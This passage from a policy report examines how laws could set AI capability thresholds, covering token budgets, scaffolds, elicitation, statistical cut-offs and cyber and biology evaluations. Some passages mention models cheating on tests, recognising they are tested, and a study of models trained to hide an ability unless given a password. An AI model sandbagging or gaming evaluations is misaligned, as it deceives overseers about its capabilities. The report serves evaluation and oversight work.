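The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of plus or minus 11 points. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because some published tests already allow 7 million tokens or more, and the table leaves out whatever a model gains before that point. This is why they are smaller than the gain in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that performance on the same benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

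The study also used existing AISI data for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even this unusually large budget was too small to measure how well the models could do.

Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. In half of the main experiment, the software told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An AI system attacking a computer gets such feedback naturally, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone growing a virus may wait days to learn whether a step has worked, so a large token budget may matter less in tests of biological help.

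The study's scoring rule also inflated the models' scores. It counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

As token budgets shrink, tests first miss a model's most demanding abilities. AISI compared 78 cyber tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability. For the best models, the horizon on cyber tasks at 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation,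 because the longest task in the suite in May would have taken a person 12 hours.

Newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. Among models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that kept testing at 2.5 million tokens for consistency would therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

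Evaluators can choose a budget in several ways. METR (2026) considers a plain score adequate if extra spending hardly changes it, but wants the metric to account for spending if the score keeps rising. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure helps show whether an attack would be worth the money, but the budget that minimizes it may be too small for the hardest tasks. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computation no longer lets a model solve new tasks. That suits a capability threshold better, because a score below the threshold is little evidence that a model lacks the capability if it ran out of tokens.

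AISI's cyber test runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so it is hard to justify a small token budget by arguing that attackers have little money. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a regulator could easily afford. But some tests now need far larger budgets. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

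### Answer format and surrounding software

Scaffolds can change a score substantially. AISI compared simple scaffolds with the best ones that outside developers had built for SWE-bench, a set of software problems. The better scaffolds made the biggest difference in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed in AISI's latest tests, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

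In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how scaffolds affect measured safety, using 60,112 scored responses from six models. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model use simple tools, another added a critic to review its answer, and the third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate copies of the model and combined their answers.

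The tool-using and critic scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Gringras traced much of this drop to an unintended effect of the scaffold's design. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Map-reduce also moved some models' scores in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

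A smaller experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy with the open-ended versions, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best on open-ended ones.

Part of each of these differences may come from the scoring, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The differences therefore do not show that the models behaved more safely in one format than in the other. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

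The study measured safety, not dangerous capability, so it can't be used to estimate how far a hacking score would move. But the general-knowledge result suggests that capability scores are also sensitive to format. If a law named a set of questions without fixing the answer format and the scoring method, scores could still shift by this much.

### Finding a model's full ability

All these effects make it hard to find out what a model can do at its best. Researchers call this work elicitation. In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described how the institute had standardised elicitation across its teams. Common techniques include writing better prompts, adding tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other.

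The protocol is a checklist with three aims. The first is to make the experiments scientifically sound, so researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. The second is to share what they learn, so they write up failures as well as successes in a common format to keep colleagues from repeating work. The third is good craft, which includes fixing obvious breakdowns, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting method that might help. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change.

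A tester can also overstate a model's ability by searching hard for the best prompts and settings. If someone tries 50 prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result, part of the improvement comes from luck or from a prompt that happens to suit those tasks. NAAIMES, drawing on AISI's protocol, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. With 100 tasks, a tester might use 4 to explore and 72 to tune the prompts and settings, and hold back the other 24 for the final score. That score is less precise because it depends on fewer tasks. A cyber range that consists of one long attack can't be divided this way, so the tester would need a second range.

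Elicitation should also reflect what the relevant attackers could do. AISI distinguishes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. A regulator worried about lone beginners could leave elaborate multi-agent systems out of its tests, but only until someone published one that a beginner could download.

A high score, once the tester has ruled out cheating, is stronger evidence than a low one. It shows that the model can do the tasks, while a low score may mean only that the tester did not find the right method. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. The paper tests techniques for doing this on models trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. In real tests nobody knows what is hidden, so testers cannot prove that they have found everything.

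### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's capture-the-flag suite was close to this point in May 2026. It had only six tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

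Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate time horizons. It kept the small budget so that it could still compare models over time, and said that this understated the models' abilities. That choice is reasonable for tracking a trend but poor for a legal threshold, where understating a model's ability could exempt it from precautions.

A threshold can still be useful after a test is saturated. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 60% on a named hacking test, and there is good evidence that models become dangerous at about that level. If every new frontier model scores 98%, the law will rightly cover all of them, and the test can still identify weaker models that are approaching 60%.

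Problems arise when the law needs to distinguish among models above the first threshold. A second tier with stricter duties for models scoring at least 95% would soon include every leading model, even if some were far more dangerous than others. A rule covering the top few per cent of models, as Cohere suggested, would also fail, because chance would largely determine the ranking of models that all score close to 100%.

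If a harder test replaces the old one, a score of 60% represents a higher level of ability. A regulator could run the same group of models on both tests and work out which score on the new one corresponds to 60% on the old. This only works before all the models score near the maximum on the old test. It would be safer for the law to describe the dangerous ability and let an agency name the current test and threshold score.

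An agency would also have reason to keep some tasks secret. Models that have seen a test's questions in training may score higher than they would on unfamiliar ones, so scores on a public test can approach the maximum without a matching improvement in the underlying ability. But developers need to know in advance what the rule measures. The agency could meet most of both needs by publishing sample tasks and the scoring method while keeping the final tasks private.

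### What two laboratories would have to agree on

At the start of 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2025, AISI reported that the international network had found in earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what the network's members agreed on, which NIST (2026) called a "preliminary consensus". Testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They should also check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, and report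 the uncertainty.

NAAIMES's guidance of July 2026 gives more detail. Together with the studies of computing budgets and answer formats, it suggests that a rule would have to settle at least the following points:

- the exact version of the model, who hosts it, and whether its safeguards are on
- the version of the task set, and which tasks the tester keeps for the final score
- the scaffold, the tools and any internet access
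- the limits on tokens, turns and time, and the model's reasoning settings
- the number of attempts, any feedback between answers, and how the attempts combine into one score
- the answer format and grading method, with a check of any AI grader against human judgement
- how to treat refusals, broken tools, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test
- how to calculate and report the uncertainty

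Some of these conditions can vary even in charts from a single institute. In AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, models had 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two easier levels of hacking task and 50 million at the two harder levels. The captions explain this, but anyone who copied the success rates into one table would be comparing results from token budgets that differ 20-fold.

Prompts are hard to standardise because one that suits one model may work badly on another and reveal little about what the second can do. NAAIMES recommends that testers always grade answers the same way, but says that whether prompts and settings must be identical depends on the purpose. For a capability threshold, it makes more sense to fix how much effort each laboratory must put into elicitation and let the prompts differ. If one laboratory then measures 55% and another measures 75% for the same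 model, the regulator should give more weight to the higher score, provided that the second laboratory tuned its prompts on separate tasks and found no cheating.

The laboratories also need to tell each other what they did, and the network has not settled how much testers should share. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) summarises a paper in which the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous biology questions or ways to get around safeguards. Under a testing law, an agency could pass those details between approved laboratories in confidence.

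The network also has not settled how to test complete AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, or what testers should do first when money is short. The French institute suggests starting with light tests and testing more thoroughly only if they reveal something that could change a decision.

The July guidance is narrower than a regulator would need. It mainly covers automatically graded questions and leaves out agent tests, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also apply to agent tests, but it gives no specific advice on building a scaffold or a simulated network. The members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round.

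## Setting a cut-off on an uncertain score

Two laboratories may get different scores even if they run a test under identical conditions. A language model can respond differently to the same task each time, and testers can run only a limited number of tasks and attempts. Sampling error is the gap between the score they measure and the success rate they would find with unlimited testing.

The invented law that covered Alder set the threshold at success in at least half of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach that threshold in about 24% of such tests. This would be a false positive, because the law would cover a model that belongs below the line. A model with a true rate of 60% would miss the threshold in about 13% of tests, a false negative. With 100 attempts, these chances fall to about 3% and 2%.

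More testing helps much less when a model's true ability is very close to the cut-off. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a rule that treats any model scoring over 25% on a benchmark as a concern. Few people would dispute that label for a model scoring 75%, but it would be odd to call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. They conclude that regulators and companies need to decide such cases by probability, which a score alone does not provide.

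### When a regulator should act

Let p be the probability, given the score, that the model's true ability is above the line. Let C<sub>FP</sub> be the loss from a false positive, such as needless audits and a delayed product, and C<sub>FN</sub> the loss from a false negative, meaning the harm that the stricter duties would have prevented.

If the regulator imposes the duties, they are a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C<sub>FN</sub>. Imposing the duties is the cheaper choice when

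(1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub> < p × C<sub>FN</sub>

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>).

The right-hand side is the bar the probability has to clear. If both mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5, and the regulator should act when the model is more likely than not to be above the line. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

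A cut-off of 0.1 means covering many models that are probably harmless. If ten models each have a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, covering them all would produce nine false alarms on average, a loss of nine units. Exempting them all would miss one dangerous model on average, which is also a loss of nine units. At any higher probability, covering them leads to a smaller expected loss than exempting them.

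The rule makes an important simplification by treating a model just over the line as equally harmful as one far beyond it. Nobody can precisely measure the harm from either kind of error, and the ratio between the two is partly a political judgement about how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a disaster. But any cut-off implies a ratio, and if the legislature states it, people can debate it openly.

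### Three models and a 65% line

We can try the rule on real results from AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, which it calls expert-level. The Decoder reported these average success rates, shown here with AISI's margins in percentage points: 71.4% (±8.0) for GPT-5.5, 68.6% (±8.7) for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% (±9.8) for GPT-5.4.

A law might set its cut-off at a true success rate of 65%. Calculating the probability that a model exceeds it from a test score requires a flat prior, which treats every level of ability as equally likely before the test, and a normal approximation, which treats the remaining uncertainty as a bell curve centred on the score.

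It also matters whether "±" means a standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, or a 95% interval, which is 1.96 times as wide. If GPT-5.4's 9.8 points are a standard error, its score is about 1.29 standard errors below the line (12.6 / 9.8). About 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side.

| Model | Score | Probability of being above 65% if ± is a 95% interval | Probability if ± is a standard error |
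|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% ± 8.0 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% ± 8.7 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 9.8 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

For GPT-5.4, the probability changes about 17-fold depending on how the margin of error is read. On one reading the model is clearly exempt, and on the other it is almost exactly at the bar. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report it published with the model, gives AISI's result for GPT-5.4 as 52.4% ± 19.2%. Because 19.2 is 1.96 times 9.8, the smaller margins are almost certainly standard errors, and the right-hand column is the one to use.

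The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are easy to classify under this law. A regulator would exempt Mythos Preview only if it believed a false alarm was at least about twice as bad as a missed danger, and GPT-5.5 only if it believed a false alarm was nearly four times as bad. GPT-5.4 is harder to classify because its unrounded probability is 0.099. The law would narrowly exempt it if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but narrowly cover it if a missed danger is ten times as bad.

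The margins of error are wide because the test is small. The published percentages are all consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times, Mythos Preview 72 and GPT-5.4 55, so three attempts separated the top two models.

If the 105 attempts were independent, GPT-5.4's standard error would be about 4.9 points. It is actually twice that because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, so five attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at five tasks. Luettgau and colleagues found the same pattern in GAIA, a test of AI agents, where models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt.

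### Better estimates from few tasks

For data of this kind, AISI researchers developed HiBayES, the statistical method that Luettgau and colleagues' paper is named after. It is a hierarchical model that groups attempts by task, tasks by subject and subjects under an overall ability, and estimates all these levels together. A result on one coding benchmark therefore slightly shifts the estimate for another, which makes estimates from small samples more stable.

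In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all the questions is about 78%, mainly because there were so many more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated the model's overall ability at roughly two thirds, midway between the two subjects, with a wide range of uncertainty. The same answers could therefore put the model above or below a legal cut-off of 75%, depending on whether the analysis accounts for the test's structure.

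Pooling pulls unusual results towards the average, so a model that is mediocre at most hacking skills and excellent at one may get too low an estimate for the skill that makes it dangerous. A regulator worried about a single skill should also look at the unpooled result.

The method also requires the tester to choose a prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors because testers usually know something from earlier models, which makes a flat prior hard to defend in many cases. In the GPT-5.4 example, the choice of prior would determine the outcome. If the regulator expected models of this kind to score around 50%, give or take 10 points, the probability that the model was above the line would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. If it expected around 70%, the probability would rise to about 0.28. A law would need to fix the prior, or the method for choosing it, before anyone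 saw the score.

The bell curve also fits small tests poorly. OpenAI's system card gives the share of expert tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once in five attempts as 90.5% ± 12.9%, which extends to an impossible 103.4%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest at least 20 to 30 data points per group for conventional methods. AISI's set of 21 tasks barely meets this minimum, and the 70-task selection in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains only eight expert tasks.

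AISI has a separate tool, optstop, for deciding when a test has gathered enough data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its main rule. After each batch of results, the software calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, and stops the test once the interval is narrower than a set width. The paper's tests used a 97% interval and a width of 5 percentage points. The software can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

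Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and no score moved by more than 2.2 points. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that savings may be smaller in tests with fewer planned attempts.

Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next attempt might reveal a dangerous ability. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

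The tool would do little to settle GPT-5.4's case. Narrowing the interval to 5 points would take roughly 1,500 expert tasks like AISI's, and repeating the existing 21 would not help much. A legal test also needs a slightly different stopping rule. It would make more sense to stop once the probability is clearly on one side of the cut-off, provided that the law sets this rule in advance. If a model scores 95% against a cut-off of 65%, the tester can stop while the interval is still quite wide, but a score of 64% may justify many more tasks.

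### What the error bars leave out

Error bars for sampling error show how much the score might change if the tester repeated the same procedure on similar tasks. They do not cover the possibility that the procedure understates the model's ability, for instance because the token budget was too small.

If weak elicitation lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points, the best estimate of its ability would be 67.4%, above the cut-off, and the probability that its ability is truly above the cut-off would rise from 0.10 to about 0.60. The 15 points are hypothetical, but some underestimate is plausible because scores on these tasks were still rising at AISI's largest token budget.

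A larger test would not solve this problem. With four times as many tasks and the same score, GPT-5.4's standard error would halve and its probability would drop to about 0.005, which would seem to clearly exempt it. But if there were a 14% chance that the model could have scored 15 points higher with better testing, the probability would return to 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a regulator gains more from having a second team try to get a higher score than from having the first team repeat the test.

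### Why success proves more than failure

A failed test is weaker evidence than a completed attack, and weak elicitation is only one reason for this. A model may also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

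Chance can also hide a real ability. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model completed the simulated company network "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time. A tester would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

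The same model failed to gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser. Even if those tasks were equally hard and independent, zero successes in 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Such a rate may not discourage an attacker who can try hundreds of times, and a regulator should not treat it as zero.

Whether a success is more reliable evidence than a failure depends on how the law words its threshold. If the rule covers any model that has completed a particular attack, luck can't easily produce a false positive. But if the rule sets an average score, such as 65% of expert tasks, a model can score above or below the threshold by luck.

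Companies already rely on tests that a model failed when they decide which precautions it needs. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attack scenarios, with one success in 16 attempts counting as a pass. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. It cited the model's limited success at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, including its failure to produce a complete working attack in a long-running test on widely used software.

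That is relevant evidence, especially because OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget, but it cannot rule out an ability that appears rarely or needs better tools. A model that could complete a scenario 5% of the time would still fail 16 attempts in a row about 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 failed one scenario that involved getting past a firewall, although the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed it.

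### What an argument from inability must add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability argument, the simplest kind for AI, is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* lays out what such an argument needs for cyberattacks, including more evidence than a low test score.

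The developer first has to identify the easiest ways the model might cause serious harm. For example, if the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to work as well as a junior security specialist, it probably cannot help with harder attacks either. The developer then has to show, using expert opinion or experiments with people, that the test tasks represent the real activity well. It also has to show that the tests followed best practice closely enough for a failure to be evidence that the model lacks the capability.

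The template also calls for a list of "defeaters", specific ways the argument could be wrong. For GPT-5.4, one defeater would be that a larger token budget would have raised the score above 65%. The developer could answer it by testing with several budgets and showing that the score had stopped rising. Another would be that the model had refused some tasks, which the developer could check by reading transcripts and retesting a version trained to refuse less.

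Tests cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for responding quickly. Developers of open-weight models need a stronger case at the outset, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. AISI adds that a full safety case would have to consider the company too, including whether its staff are properly trained and its safety culture is good.

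### Margins, early warnings and repeat tests

A safety margin is the gap between the level a law defines as dangerous and the lower score that triggers regulation. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments and companies to build margins into their thresholds to allow for uncertainty about the risk and the precautions against it. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety than wait for better data.

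The decision rule already implies a margin. With a bar of 0.1, a flat prior and a normal approximation, the regulator should act on any score above a cut-off set 1.28 standard errors below the line. For a standard error of 9.8 points, the margin is 12.6 points and the cut-off is just over 52.4%, which is why GPT-5.4 is a close call. Four times as many tasks would shrink the margin to 6.3 points. A law that let the margin vary this way would give developers a reason to pay for larger tests, although a fixed margin would be easier to understand.

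This margin allows only for sampling error. Adding 15 points to it for weak elicitation would lower the cut-off to about 37%. The law would then clearly cover GPT-5.4, and also Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 48.6% on the same tasks.

An early-warning level is a score set below the main threshold that triggers preparation, such as more thorough testing or work on safeguards. It is useful because abilities can jump from one release to the next. OpenAI's score on the expert tasks rose by 19 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 would have reached a warning level of 45%, giving the company and the regulator one release's notice before a model scored over 65%.

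Repeat tests can catch changes in the model as well as mistakes in the original result. In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and "Cooling Tower" in three, up from none. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large in the newer version's favour would occur almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are more informative because they show an ability that AISI had not seen in any model.

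Published results for the same model can also differ. In OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The Decoder reported two completions, and AISI later reported three. Differences in the model version or the test set-up might explain this, but chance alone could produce a gap this large.

A law that requires repeat tests should say how to combine the results. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring below the cut-off in any one test, a company that can take the test three times and submit only the lowest score has a 27% chance of avoiding the rules that the cut-off triggers. The regulator should require companies to submit every result, and should pool those from the same version of the model. If the model has changed, newer results should count for more.

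### The cost of catching harmless models

Wide margins inevitably cover some models that are not dangerous. Each false alarm takes up the developer's time and money, as well as the time of expert testers, who are scarce. It may also keep a useful product from potential users, including people who defend computer networks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, raises this objection to compute thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Like the supporters of the two-stage design, it would use them only as a first filter.

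The same approach works for a capability threshold with a wide margin, because under the decision rule the bar depends on how harmful a false alarm would be, so different duties should have different bars. If the duty is a second round of testing, missing a danger might be 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a bar of 0.02. If the duty is a ban on release, the two errors might be equally bad, which gives a bar of 0.5. With these invented ratios, GPT-5.4 would have to be tested again but could stay on the market, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would be over both bars.

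This reply works only if the early duties are light and useful. A month of extra testing may be a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. A duty that only produces paperwork prevents no harm, so C<sub>FN</sub> is close to zero and the duty is not worth imposing at any probability. A second test is worth running if it can change the decision and if the result arrives before the model is too widely available to restrict. For example, a second test of GPT-5.4 could change the decision by trying larger budgets and better tools.

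## Whether a high score means real danger

If further testing proved that GPT-5.4 can solve 70% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the regulator would know that the model was over the 65% line. The regulator still would not know whether criminals using GPT-5.4 could break into more companies, which is the harm the legislators had in mind.

Whether a high score means real danger is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users care about, which is a quality nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or dangerousness. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a test score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random error. Adding tasks and attempts reduces only the random error, so a very precise test can still measure the wrong thing.

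### The links between a score and harm

A model's ability leads to harm only if several other things also happen.

| Link | What has to happen | Whether capability tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can do the dangerous task | Yes, within the limits of the test |
| Access | An attacker can get hold of the model and past its safeguards | Only if testers leave the safeguards on and try to beat them |
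| Willing actor | Someone wants to cause the harm and tries to | No |
| Remaining obstacles | The attacker manages the steps that the model can't do, such as obtaining materials | Partly, in trials with human participants |
| Defences | The target fails to stop the attack | Rarely |
| Damage | The successful attack does serious harm | No |

Two models with the same score can pose very different risks. Few criminals will use Alder if its developer gives it only to 50 vetted security firms, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

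A model's ability is also a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models on chemical and biological subjects. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous answers, and when the more resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable. The paper describes dangerous capability as a potential for harm, separate from harm that has occurred.

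Defences are hard to include in tests because testers would have to build and staff them. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so its early tests of Mythos Preview could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT.

The missing links often make the real harm smaller than a score suggests. But a test can also miss part of a model's ability, so the score may understate the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

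### A biology trial in a real laboratory

In biology, the gap between a test and the real activity can be wide. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. In AISI's trial, models also helped non-experts write feasible instructions for recovering a virus. If those results carried over to the laboratory, beginners with a model should do far better there too.

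*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers.

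The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

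The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the table, P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

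The models made no significant difference to the main measure, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The result for regular attenders is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment and was one of several comparisons.

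The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

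The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 13% chance that the models at least doubled a beginner's likelihood of success. A regulator that counted a doubling as dangerous, and considered a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, would act on any chance above 10%, so its rules would narrowly have covered these models.

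Several things may explain why strong written scores did not carry over. Experts write the test questions in technical language, and an expert can often spot a wrong answer. Beginners may not know what to ask or which answers to doubt. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the participants may have missed some of what the models could do. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

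The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps, so it probably overstates what a beginner could achieve alone. But the models are now more than a year old, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### What Anthropic's biology thresholds measure

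*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's safety framework with those of other companies. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

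In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached the lower threshold. It took the same position on Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, but judged that Opus 4.7 had not reached the higher threshold. Opus 4 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, so Anthropic was applying strict precautions to a model that gave beginners no clear benefit in the laboratory. Its decision is compatible with that result because Anthropic acted as a precaution before the trial began, and the trial could not rule out a dangerous amount of help.

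A bigger problem is the wording of the thresholds. In its safety report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It also said the higher threshold, read literally, would cover "many models already", because they give significant help to people working on new weapons. The company thought that reading didn't match the risk it was worried about well, and said it would probably revise the text.

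Better tests alone can't fix this, because "significantly help" doesn't specify how much help is too much. A legislator could instead write a threshold in the same form as the trial's result, covering any model that at least doubles beginners' success at a stated set of laboratory tasks. That threshold would still leave out the later stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues note that most biology tests concentrate on information and planning, and that there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with turning a biological agent into a weapon and spreading it.

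### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Cyber tests are closer to the real activity, since a model can attack a computer in a test much as it would outside one. But they can still measure the wrong skill. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then build an exploit, which uses that weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, looks at these two skills separately.

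Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 sets of cyber tests into one index and used it to estimate how far models were ahead of the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests.

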